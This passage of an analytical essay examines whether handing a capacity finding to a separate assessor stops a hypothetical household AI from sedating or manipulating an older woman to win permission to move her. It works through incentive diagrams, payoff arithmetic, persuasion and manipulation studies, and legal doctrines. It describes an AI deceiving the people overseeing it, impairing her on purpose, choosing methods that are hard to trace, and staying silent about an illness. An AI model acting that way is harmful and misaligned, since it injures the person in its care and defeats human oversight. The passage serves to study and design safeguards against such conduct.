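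The commission says these changes show that the service is an important safeguard. That seems fair, although the second doctor substantially altered or blocked the plan in only about one case in 20. The figures also leave out patients whom no second doctor assessed. More than a quarter of the year's 15,999 requests were cancelled, most often because the patient had already left hospital. Some of those patients may have spent their whole stay on treatment that no outsider had approved.

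For Ruth, the main limitation is that these doctors review treatment plans more than capacity. Hospitals had recorded a lack of capacity in 86% of requests, but the commission does not report how often the second doctor disagreed. For most medication, disagreement would seldom change the result, because even a patient with capacity cannot veto it. The 79% is therefore almost no help in estimating how common false findings are. Most consultations also took place online, where it may be harder to notice that a patient is drowsy or that the ward is affecting their answers.

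The commission also received 3,758 post-certification reports from clinicians, and about one in five needed some follow-up. Its panel of clinicians questioned, for example, long courses of drugs for agitation, because the benefits fade quickly while risks such as falls increase. A panel like this might notice if the household AI kept Ruth sedated for months, but only if the AI reported the drugs accurately.

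Tribunals also tend to uphold detention. In 2024/25 they discharged 1,631 patients and refused to discharge 15,326, so patients succeeded in about 10% of decisions. But clinicians discharged another 9,323 applicants before a hearing, nearly six times as many as the tribunals did.

| Patients | Discharged by clinicians before a hearing | Discharged by a tribunal | Refused by a tribunal | Tribunal discharge rate |
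| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detained for assessment | 3,662 | 621 | 5,185 | 11% |
| Other unrestricted patients | 5,652 | 421 | 8,761 | 5% |
| Restricted patients | 9 | 589 | 1,380 | 30% |

Restricted patients are mostly offenders whom a criminal court has placed under special controls, and a clinician normally needs the Justice Secretary's consent to discharge them. This may explain their higher success rate. In the other groups, clinicians can release the patients with the strongest cases, which leaves the weaker cases for the tribunal. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups differ in many ways and most of the restricted patients who succeeded won a conditional discharge.

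It is also unclear why the clinicians released 9,323 people. Some patients had probably recovered while they waited. In other cases, the clinician may have looked at the file, realised that the detention would be hard to defend and ended it. Only the second kind of release would be due to the tribunal, and the published totals do not separate the two.

### Why a high agreement rate is hard to interpret

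A reviewer may agree with nearly every decision because the decisions are good, because the reviewer defers to whoever made them, or because the prospect of review has deterred bad ones.

Let *q* be the share of proposals that are faulty, and *s* the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer changes. If the reviewer never changes a sound proposal, the share of all proposals changed is *q* × *s*. England's second doctors changed or blocked about 20% of plans. That rate would result if 20% of plans were faulty and the doctors caught every one, or if 40% were faulty and they missed half.

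Deterrence complicates this further, because *q* can fall when *s* rises. In two hypothetical hospitals, 30% of plans would be faulty without review. In the first, clinicians know the reviewing doctor is strict, so they correct most faults beforehand and only 5% of their plans are faulty at review. The doctor catches 80% of those. In the second, clinicians plan as if there were no review, and the doctor catches about 13% of the faults. Both doctors change about 4% of plans, but 1% of patients in the first hospital end up with a faulty plan, compared with 26% in the second.

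The majority in Washington v. Harper used agreement rates to argue that outside reviewers might add little. An independent doctor at an Oregon hospital had agreed to forced medication in 95% of cases, and an independent psychiatrist in Ohio had upheld the internal reviewer's recommendation every time. Internal reviewers approved only 75% of cases in Ohio and 67% at a Minnesota hospital, so insiders evidently can be willing to refuse. The Ohio psychiatrist's 100% agreement rate could mean that there was little left to correct, because the internal reviewer had already turned down a quarter of the cases, but it could equally mean that the psychiatrist was deferring to that reviewer.

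Better data could separate them. Researchers could measure deference by giving the same cases to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group what the first assessor had concluded. If the informed group agreed with the first assessor much more often, some of its agreement would be deference. They could estimate *s* by slipping in cases with a known fault, such as a report that misquotes the patient, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Both tests would be much cheaper with an AI assessor than with doctors, because a designer can run the AI on thousands of recorded cases.

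Deterrence is harder to measure because it changes what people propose before any review takes place. Researchers could introduce review at different times in different hospitals and compare the proposals before and after. They could also study English hospitals, where medication without consent needs a second opinion only after three months. If clinicians often reduced doses shortly before that point, the prospect of review would probably be part of the reason. In Ruth's case, a designer would need a record of every override the household AI considered and dropped, as well as those it sent for approval.

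### How well capacity assessors agree

Studies of capacity assessment avoid some of these problems, because the assessors judge the same person without knowing each other's verdicts. The results vary widely between studies.

The kappa of 0.14 that Appelbaum cites comes from *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson and colleagues, 1997). The five physicians, all experienced in assessing dementia patients, judged capacity from videotapes of 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, without knowing who had the disease. They reached 98% agreement on the healthy group but only 56% on the patients, and seven of the ten pairs of physicians differed significantly in judging the patients.

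Agreement was much better in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005). Two interviewers separately saw 55 newly admitted patients at a London hospital. Each combined an ordinary clinical interview with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured conversation about the patient's own treatment that covers the four abilities. The interviewers agreed in 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.82, even though the interviews were one to seven days apart and a patient's condition could have changed in between.

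Much of the difference probably comes from the patients. People with mild Alzheimer's disease tend to be near the cut-off, where small differences in standards decide the verdict. The London group had a range of diagnoses and probably included more people clearly above or below it. The type of impairment may matter too. Among patients who understood their treatment well, Owen and colleagues (2013) found that judgements of capacity depended more on appreciation in psychiatric patients and more on reasoning in medical patients. Assessors may find it easier to agree that someone denies being ill than on how much muddled reasoning is too much.

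The assessors also had different information. The physicians in the Alzheimer's study had only the videotapes, while the London interviewers knew each patient's history and could ask their own questions. Cairns and colleagues tested the effect of such information by giving interview transcripts to four senior clinicians. The mean kappa was 0.60 with transcripts alone and 0.84 with a second set of transcripts that came with summaries of about 200 words on each patient's history and risks. Practice may have contributed to the increase, because the clinicians rated the set with summaries second.

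Giving assessors the same background information makes them agree more, but it also makes them less independent because they share any errors it contains, as with the two assessors who read the household AI's diary.

Assessors also need a common standard. When the four clinicians discussed the cases that had divided them, they found that they disagreed mainly about how to judge inconsistency. For some, a few sensible answers or a brief moment of insight was enough, while others treated any significant wavering as incapacity. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* illustrates how much the standard can matter. When the researchers based their cut-offs on normal scores, 31 of their Alzheimer's patients, or 84%, fell short on at least one ability. With cut-offs based on expert judgement, only 23 of the same patients did.

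Capacity assessments in ordinary practice are probably less consistent than those in the London study. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR for monoclonal anti–beta-amyloid antibodies*, report that only 4% of psychiatrists use tools like the MacCAT-T, and that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with mild cognitive impairment. Even in the London study, the interviewers agreed only moderately with the patients' own clinical teams (kappa 0.51).

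Clinicians on general medical wards may both miss incapacity and find it in patients who have capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) covers 195 patients at a Swiss hospital, 38 of whom were obviously incapable because they were unconscious or severely impaired. A senior psychiatrist found 14 of the others incapable. Based on the study's percentages, experienced clinicians identified about eight of these 14, and also judged about five patients incapable whom the psychiatrist thought capable. If the psychiatrist was right, more than a third of the clinicians' findings of incapacity in these less obvious cases were wrong.

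But the psychiatrist could have been wrong. Cairns and colleagues point out that no gold standard for capacity exists, so their study could measure agreement but not accuracy. They also suspected that raters shared a bias toward finding capacity in patients who made the apparently correct choice and accepted treatment. Two assessors with that bias could both wrongly conclude that Ruth lacks capacity because she refuses to move, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

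## Whether splitting the roles removes the incentive to cause incapacity

The case for taking the finding away from the household AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI gains if somebody finds that Ruth lacks capacity, because it may then move her and raise its welfare score.
2. After the split, a separate assessor makes the finding.
3. Therefore, the AI no longer has a reason to influence the finding.

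Both premises are true, but the conclusion would follow only if the AI had no way to influence the finding except by making it. Students do not mark their own exams, but they can raise their marks by studying, and a fair examiner gives them a reason to. Similarly, a fair assessor's finding depends on Ruth's actual capacity, which the AI can lower through her medicines, her sleep and what she hears about her options.

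The split helps prevent some false findings. An AI that does not write the report cannot declare Ruth incapable itself. It could still give the assessor a misleading diary, but an assessor who interviews Ruth and talks to her daughter may notice that the diary is misleading. These interviews give little protection if the AI has caused Ruth's incapacity, because the finding is then correct.

### Following the arrows

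Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed a method for checking arguments like this one in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the agent's decision, the relevant facts and the agent's utility, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. An arrow means that one node directly influences another. In one of their examples, an algorithm chooses which posts to show a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the algorithm could get more utility by changing the user's opinions.

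The algorithm has a control incentive on the user's opinions, because influencing them helps it reach its goal. Under Theorem 18 in the paper, a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node.

When the household AI makes the finding itself, two such paths run through the finding:

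- AI's decision → finding → permission → welfare score
- AI's decision → capacity → finding → permission → welfare score

A separate assessor closes the shorter path by removing the direct arrow from the AI's decision to the finding. The longer path, which runs through Ruth's capacity and the assessor, stays open, so by the theorem the diagram still admits a control incentive on Ruth's capacity, the finding and the permission. Adding an authoriser and a court would lengthen this path without breaking it, as long as their decisions depend on the finding. An assessor who ignored Ruth's capacity would break the path but would be useless. Rules that target other links are more promising, such as withholding permission when the AI caused the incapacity.

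Formally, let *U* be the utility an agent expects from its best policy, and let *U*(*X*, *d*) be what it would expect if it kept to that policy but the variable *X* took the value it would have had under another decision, *d*. The agent has a control incentive on *X* if some *d* makes *U*(*X*, *d*) differ from *U*, whichever of its best policies it follows. A medicine schedule affects Ruth's blood pressure and her pain as well as her capacity. The AI has a control incentive on her capacity if the change in capacity from a different schedule would alter its expected score with the other effects held fixed.

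The path has to start at the AI's decision. An earlier version of the theory, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted every variable that an agent would benefit from controlling. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that a chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Ruth's AI can influence her medicine but not Parliament, so it has no control incentive over the presumption of capacity, even though it would gain if Parliament abolished that presumption.

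The incentive can arise only if the diagram has an open path. An open path means that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, but it does not prove that the incentive exists in a particular home. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also cannot show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

The theorem covers one decision by one agent, so it treats the assessor as a fixed rule that turns evidence into findings. A real assessor might learn that Ruth is always drowsy on appointment days and start arriving unannounced. An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent two parties who respond to each other; according to *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), that requires a multi-agent version. A suspicious assessor could make interference harder, and perhaps too risky to attempt. But any useful assessor must find incapacity more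 often when Ruth lacks capacity than when she has it, and the AI can still exploit that connection if it can impair her without leaving obvious signs.

### What interference is worth to the AI

We need numbers to tell whether the incentive is strong enough to matter. Suppose moving Ruth adds *G* = 10 points to the AI's score. She has a 5% chance of lacking capacity on the day of her assessment if the AI leaves her alone, and a 40% chance if it interferes, for example by scheduling her medicine so that it sedates her. Interfering lowers the AI's score by *k* = 1 point, which covers the effort, the risk of discovery and whatever harm to Ruth the score counts.

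The assessor detects real incapacity at a rate of *s*, and wrongly finds incapacity at a rate of *f* when Ruth has capacity. Without interference, the chance of a finding of incapacity is 0.05*s* + 0.95*f*. With interference, it is 0.40*s* + 0.60*f*. The difference is 0.35(*s* − *f*), so the AI's expected gain from interfering is:

0.35 × (*s* − *f*) × *G* − *k*

The table applies the formula to several arrangements. The last two rows assume that the assessors' errors are independent of one another.

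| Who makes the finding | *s* | *f* | Chance of a finding without interference | Chance with interference | AI's gain from interfering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI, at will | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | −1 |
| A perfect assessor | 1 | 0 | 5% | 40% | 2.5 |
| A good assessor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 23% | 44% | 1.1 |
| A poor assessor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 41% | 48% | −0.3 |
| Two good assessors who must agree | 0.64 | 0.04 | 7% | 28% | 1.1 |
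| A majority of three good assessors | 0.90 | 0.10 | 14% | 42% | 1.8 |

An AI that can certify incapacity at will has no reason to sedate Ruth, because it gets its finding whatever state she is in and would lose a point for interfering. If a perfect assessor makes the finding instead, the AI can no longer lie about her capacity, but it gains 2.5 points by incapacitating her.

The gain from impairing Ruth depends on *s* − *f*, which measures how closely the findings follow her real condition. A more accurate assessor has a larger *s* − *f*, so improving accuracy also increases this gain. With these numbers, interference produces a net gain whenever *s* − *f* is more than about 0.29.

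Choosing a poor assessor to deter interference would be a mistake. The poor assessor in the table does deter interference, but it finds Ruth incapable 41% of the time when nobody has touched her medicines, and 38 of those 41 percentage points are false findings. With a perfect assessor and an AI that interferes, she is found incapable 40% of the time, so she would be about as likely to lose her home either way.

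Adding assessors does not remove the incentive either. If two good assessors must agree, Ruth's chance of being found to lack capacity without interference drops from 23% to 7%, but the AI's gain from interfering stays at 1.1 points. A majority vote among three makes the panel more accurate but raises the gain to 1.8 points. On this arithmetic, a two-doctor rule works well against false findings but does not reduce the AI's incentive to cause real incapacity.

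The split may still be worth having. Even if the AI interferes, a perfect assessor reduces the chance that Ruth will be found incapable from 100% to 40%. But the AI now has a reason to damage her mind, which it did not need to do before. If the damage is slight and passes in a day, Ruth is probably better off with the split. If interference risks a fall or lasting harm, she might not be.

Exploited incapacity fits the same formula. Suppose Ruth's infection gives her a 40% chance of lacking capacity if the AI says nothing, and a 5% chance if it calls the doctor. Then *k* is mainly the amount by which the untreated infection lowers the score, plus the risk that somebody blames the AI. Silence takes no effort and looks much like an oversight, so an AI might exploit an infection even when sedating her would not be worthwhile.

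All these figures are invented, and others would give different answers. If *k* were above 3.5, interference would not be worthwhile even with a perfect assessor. But *G* grows with the breadth of the permission, because a single move is worth less to the AI than authority over everything Ruth does. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) compares a future in which AI makes people's choices for them to a conservatorship, which is guardianship over a person's finances, property and life choices. If one finding gave the AI that much authority, *G* might be many times larger, while the downside of a week of sedation would be no greater than before.

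### When the incentive is absent

Some AI systems would have no reason to interfere, because one of the assumptions behind the calculation would not hold for them.

The AI may not plan far enough ahead. Sedating Ruth on Monday would benefit the AI only after the assessor's visit on Thursday and the move a week later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the reward for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for results, and it credits each step with the rewards of later steps as well as its own. MONA rewards the system only for its next step. To keep the system from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to be useful later.

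The researchers used the control incentive criterion to prove that an ordinarily trained agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over its present state, its present reward and the overseer's present approval. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests, so it received high reward for bad code. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

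For Ruth, this would remove the direct reward for a plan that runs from Monday's sedative to next week's move. It would not stop the AI from misdescribing a single step, for example by telling the overseer that the sedative is to help her sleep. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating can return if approval depends on results, as it would if the overseer rated Monday's schedule after learning that the move had gone through. With this protection, the AI would also perform worse, because it would not learn good long-term plans that the overseer failed to appreciate.

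Another possibility is that the AI cannot affect Ruth's capacity. A system that only reads her calendar aloud has few ways to do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system's incentive to change people depends on how easily it can influence them, and that planning over a longer period gives it more opportunities. The paper suggests that designers could restrict what a system can do. For instance, a pharmacist could take over Ruth's prescriptions. But the household AI is useful to her because it manages so much of her life, and without the medicines it would still control information and contacts. Restricting its actions would also not help with the infection, where it only has to keep quiet.

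Finally, the AI may value Ruth's capacity for its own sake. Suppose its score includes *V* points if she has capacity on the day of the assessment. Interference makes this 35 percentage points less likely, so the gain from interfering becomes 0.35 × [(*s* − *f*) × *G* − *V*] − *k*. With a perfect assessor, interference still raises the AI's expected score unless *V* exceeds about 7.1, nearly three quarters of the value of the move itself. A small bonus for capacity would therefore not remove the incentive, and one large enough for this decision might be too small for a more valuable one. With a very large bonus, the AI might withhold a strong painkiller that Ruth wants.

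Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems whose goals humans can override. Clark argues that a goal of improving people's welfare does not stop an AI from manipulating those who could veto its plans, unless the goal also values their informed decision for its own sake. If autonomy is one term in a sum, manipulation counts against a plan but a large enough gain can outweigh it, whereas no gain can justify manipulation if autonomy is a constraint. Ruth's refusal is a veto over one plan, so the argument applies fairly well to her case.

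The household AI's rule falls short of such a constraint. It forbids any override while Ruth has capacity, which protects the decisions she makes during that time, but it does not protect her capacity itself. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) addresses a similar gap in rules about switching an AI off. It treats obedience as insufficient because an AI could manipulate the human before they give any instruction. It also requires the AI to keep the human vigilant, meaning ready to ask for a shutdown when one is needed. Ruth's AI has no comparable duty to preserve her capacity.

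### Whether a system acts on its incentive

A control incentive is a property of the decision problem, so it predicts an AI's behaviour only if the AI is, as Carey and colleagues put it, "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Carroll and colleagues list several reasons why a system might not act on an incentive, including limited data, too little training, low ability and training that settles on another strategy. They also warn that manipulation can appear without any incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative text from the internet.

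Experiments show that training can turn an incentive into behaviour quite easily. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Some users had background notes that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it higher ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The others were described as independent and rated sound advice more highly.

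Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it gave the rest appropriate advice. The model had been safety-trained and initially behaved almost entirely well in this setting. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to reveal the change, and adding safety data to the training did little to prevent it.

This weakens the hope that an AI would be safe if it did not deliberate about Ruth's capacity. The training method sampled many conversations and reinforced those with the best ratings, so the model did not have to work out a plan against anyone. If a developer trained household AIs on their welfare scores across thousands of homes, a habit of scheduling sedatives before assessments could spread the same way, because those homes would score higher. This is an extrapolation, since the chatbot exploited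 weaknesses its users already had and did not create any, and both the users and their ratings were simulated.

Later work found that the outcome varies greatly with the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from those of Williams and colleagues, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. It measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users and compared this with the model's size.

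| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and harmful exploitation |
| --- | --- |
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General chatbot asked for advice about a harmful act | +0.81 |
| Questions about politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more dangerous as general advisers. In the therapy setting, they found ways to earn high ratings without doing harm. When the researchers varied the settings one feature at a time, the reversal depended on details such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it was told about a user's vulnerability or had to infer it. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

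A designer therefore could not rely on a model's size or general safety scores to show that it would not impair Ruth's capacity. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, so even the direction of the effect in a household AI is uncertain. The designer would have to test that particular system in simulated homes, with the same assessment rule and reward.

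Such a test also needs a way to distinguish a purpose from a side effect, since some useful medicines cause drowsiness. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers one. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to receive it anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

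Suppose the household AI prefers a sedating painkiller to a milder one in a simulation. The designer can change the simulation so that both drugs leave Ruth equally confused. If the AI still chooses the stronger drug, it probably does so for the pain relief. If it no longer has a preference, her confusion was the reason for its choice. The same experiment could show whether an AI that was slow to report an infection had simply missed it. Ward and colleagues prove that their notion of intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive, so the variables to test are those on the path from decision to score. The test is harder to run in a real home, because nobody can repeat Ruth's week with the other drug.

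### How far an AI could get by talking

Drugs can impair capacity no matter who schedules them, so the household AI's control of Ruth's medicines gives it a proven way to interfere. Its daily conversations with her might also lead her to accept the move, in which case the AI would not need an override, or they might weaken the abilities that an assessor tests.

Getting Ruth to agree is not necessarily an abuse. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The control incentive criterion does not make this distinction, because a path runs from the AI's decision through Ruth's beliefs to its score even if it changes her mind by describing the facility honestly. Clark proposes an additional test of an AI's influence over its overseers: whether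 the AI would do just as well if their beliefs about its conduct were guaranteed to be true. An AI that persuaded Ruth honestly would pass a similar test, and one that relied on hiding the help available at home would fail.

In experiments, AI systems are strong persuaders when people talk with them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AI moved people's views about 5 points more than these experts did and also got people to give more real money to charity.

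Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. In follow-ups, about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States.

AI persuasion is much weaker when it is covert and the subject comes up only in passing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups and followed them for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted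 attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through an attempt to persuade them. Tadepalli likewise sees no real-world sign of the persuasive power that AI has shown in studies. Advice may not change behaviour much either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

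This is partly good news for Ruth. In the payoff example, even with a perfect assessor, interference has to raise the chance of incapacity by more than 10 percentage points before it benefits the AI. If covert conversation affected capacity as weakly as it affected political opinions, the AI would not benefit from it. But capacity is different from opinion, and Ruth could still want to stay at home while losing the ability to explain why. She is also more vulnerable than the participants, who could get information elsewhere and for whom economic policy presumably came up only now and then. Ruth's AI manages much of what she hears and could bring up the move every day.

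Covert influence was far more effective in a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Its 233 participants discussed hypothetical problems with an AI and rated the possible responses before and after. In emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people, participants who talked to an AI with a hidden harmful aim switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% for those who talked to a neutral one. Most did not seem to notice the manipulation, since about 86% of those with the manipulative AI found it helpful, almost the same share as with the neutral AI.

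The two covert experiments differ in ways that probably explain much of the gap between their results. Sabour and colleagues had an AI help participants with invented problems on which they had no settled view. Velez and colleagues tried to change views that people already held, in conversations that were mostly about something else. Ruth's wish to stay at home is a settled view, so it should be harder to shift. A new question about her care, such as whether to accept a different sleeping pill, would be more like the invented problems. She might well follow the AI's advice, and the pill could then impair her capacity even if conversation had not changed her wish to stay at home.

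Neither study measured decision-making capacity, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress. An older woman with an infection or early dementia may be easier to influence than their participants, but the trial cannot show by how much.

A smaller effect, such as doubt, could also matter to an assessor. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. Some of the senior clinicians in the London study counted significant wavering as incapacity, although doubt is not incapacity and a person who reconsiders after hearing a good argument is reasoning well.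 If the AI spent the week before the assessment raising doubts, Ruth might tell the assessor that she wants to stay and then that she is no longer sure, and a strict assessor could wrongly find that she lacks capacity even though the AI had not impaired her.

Longer-term effects are harder to study. Xu and colleagues describe what they call substitution, in which a system gradually takes over functions that used to belong to the user, who may be content with this. If the household AI has compared Ruth's options and recommended one for three years, she may have become less able to compare them herself, even though nobody intended it and every recommendation was helpful. An eight-week experiment is too short to detect this. To look for it without putting anyone at risk, researchers could give older people the same structured capacity interview before and after a few years with such an assistant,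 and compare them with similar people who don't have one.

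## Rules that take away the gain from causing incapacity

A designer who cannot keep the household AI from influencing Ruth's capacity can still try to remove the AI's gain from that influence. In the payoff example with a perfect assessor, interference gave the AI an extra 35% chance of the 10-point move, which was worth 3.5 points, but subtracted 1 point. A rule could reduce the 3.5-point gain or stop the AI from counting it.

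*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proves that, for agents that always choose the option with the highest expected payoff, an intervention changes behaviour only if it changes what they can do, what they get or what they believe. Telling the AI in its instructions that it will gain nothing from interference changes only what it believes, and only as long as experience does not contradict the warning. If nobody investigates why people like Ruth become confused, training on results from thousands of homes would teach household AIs that the warning is not enforced.

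### Tracing the cause

Under the most direct rule, the AI gets no authority from incapacity it caused. After a finding of incapacity, an investigator checks Ruth's medicines, her sleep and what people have told her. If the investigator traces the incapacity to the AI, the AI may not move her.

Let *t* be the chance that the investigator traces incapacity the AI has caused. Ruth would have lacked capacity 5% of the time anyway, and the rule leaves those cases alone. The AI's gain from interfering is then:

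0.35 × (1 − *t*) × 10 − 1 = 2.5 − 3.5*t*

This reaches zero when *t* is 2.5/3.5, so interference is no longer worthwhile once the chance of tracing exceeds about 71%. The threshold is high because an AI that gets caught loses little. It loses 1 point and goes without a permission it would probably not have had anyway.

A penalty makes being caught more expensive. If the AI also loses 10 points whenever the investigator traces the incapacity to it, the expected penalty is 0.35 × *t* × 10, and the gain becomes:

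3.5 × (1 − *t*) − 3.5*t* − 1 = 2.5 − 7*t*

The threshold drops to about 36%. It would drop to about 19% if an auditor checked the medicine schedule whether or not Ruth became confused, because the AI would then risk the penalty for failed attempts too.

The penalty also has to increase with the authority a finding gives the AI. If one finding gave it authority over all of Ruth's affairs, worth 100 points, a penalty of 10 would deter it only if the chance of tracing exceeded 88%. A penalty of 100 would lower that threshold to 49%.

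An average detection rate can be misleading because the AI chooses the method. Suppose investigators trace nine out of ten cases of sedation but only two out of ten cases of broken sleep. If broken sleep impairs Ruth just as much and takes the same effort, the AI will disrupt her sleep, so the relevant detection rate is 20%.

The main difficulty is that confusion in a 78-year-old often has several possible causes, and the AI keeps many of the records needed to tell them apart. An honest AI may also give Ruth a painkiller that she needs but that confuses her. If it lost 10 points for that, it would have a reason to leave her in pain.

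A designer could respond by giving the AI no authority unless evidence from outside its control, such as a pharmacist's records or a blood test, points to an innocent cause. This would raise *t* without better investigation. It would also keep the AI from acting in some cases of natural incapacity, which is acceptable only if someone else can decide for Ruth.

### How the law treats people who profit from their own wrong

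Courts have long dealt with people who bring about the event that benefits them. In 1882 a New York teenager, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and might have changed the will. The wills statute made no exception for murderers, but in Riggs v. Palmer (1889) the state's highest court refused to let him inherit. This principle, now known as the slayer rule, generally applies to intentional killings. Many jurisdictions treat the killer as having died before the victim, so the property goes to the next person in line.

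American criminal courts have a related rule called forfeiture by wrongdoing. A defendant can normally exclude a witness's statement to the police if the defence never had a chance to question the witness, but can lose that right by causing the witness's absence. In Giles v. California (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant loses the right only if he intended to prevent the testimony. Giles had killed his former girlfriend, and the state courts had admitted her statements without asking whether he did it to stop her from testifying.

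Motive matters less in contract law. Under the prevention doctrine, a party who wrongfully stops a condition from being met cannot rely on that failure. The doctrine can apply even when the party simply does nothing. For example, if someone agrees to buy a house on the condition that he can get a mortgage, then changes his mind and never applies for one, he cannot use the missing mortgage to escape the deal.

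For Ruth, it would make sense to use different standards for authority and punishment. The AI should lose its authority if it caused her incapacity, whatever its purpose, because an honest AI loses only a power that somebody else can exercise. The 10-point penalty should require evidence of purpose, as in Giles, so that the AI does not withhold painkillers to avoid the penalty. The simulation test based on Ward and colleagues' work could provide some of that evidence because it separates purposes from side effects.

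The house buyer's case suggests how to extend the rule to incapacity that an AI exploits but did not cause. If the AI has a duty to report signs of illness and says nothing about Ruth's infection, it should not be able to rely on the confusion that follows. Without such a duty, an inquiry limited to the cause of her confusion would blame the infection and clear the AI.

The timing of the inquiry matters more for Ruth than it did for Palmer's relatives. A court can withhold an inheritance until it knows how the victim died, but Ruth may already have lost her home if the inquiry into her incapacity comes after the move.

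### Sedation after the Supreme Court's 2026 judgment

UK courts have recently had to consider what follows when drugs given by a carer keep someone from objecting. In the 2014 Cheshire West case, the UK Supreme Court had adopted a simple test for people who lack the capacity to consent to their living arrangements. They were deprived of their liberty, and therefore entitled to safeguards, if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were content.

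On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court overruled that decision. According to the court's official summary, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), decision-makers must now weigh several factors, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and whether the person objects. People who lack legal capacity can still validly consent to confinement if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them.

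The judgment gives more weight to how people feel about where they live. But it also gives carers something to gain from making a person seem content, because the safeguards may then no longer apply. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, three charities that intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. In Ruth's case, the same sedative could first take away her capacity to refuse the move and then, in the facility, stop her from making the objections that would entitle her to independent assessments.

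The judges dealt with part of this problem. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) note in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the judgment treats sedatives as relevant where they can suppress a person's objections. If there is serious doubt about what the person wants, nobody may infer that they have validly consented.

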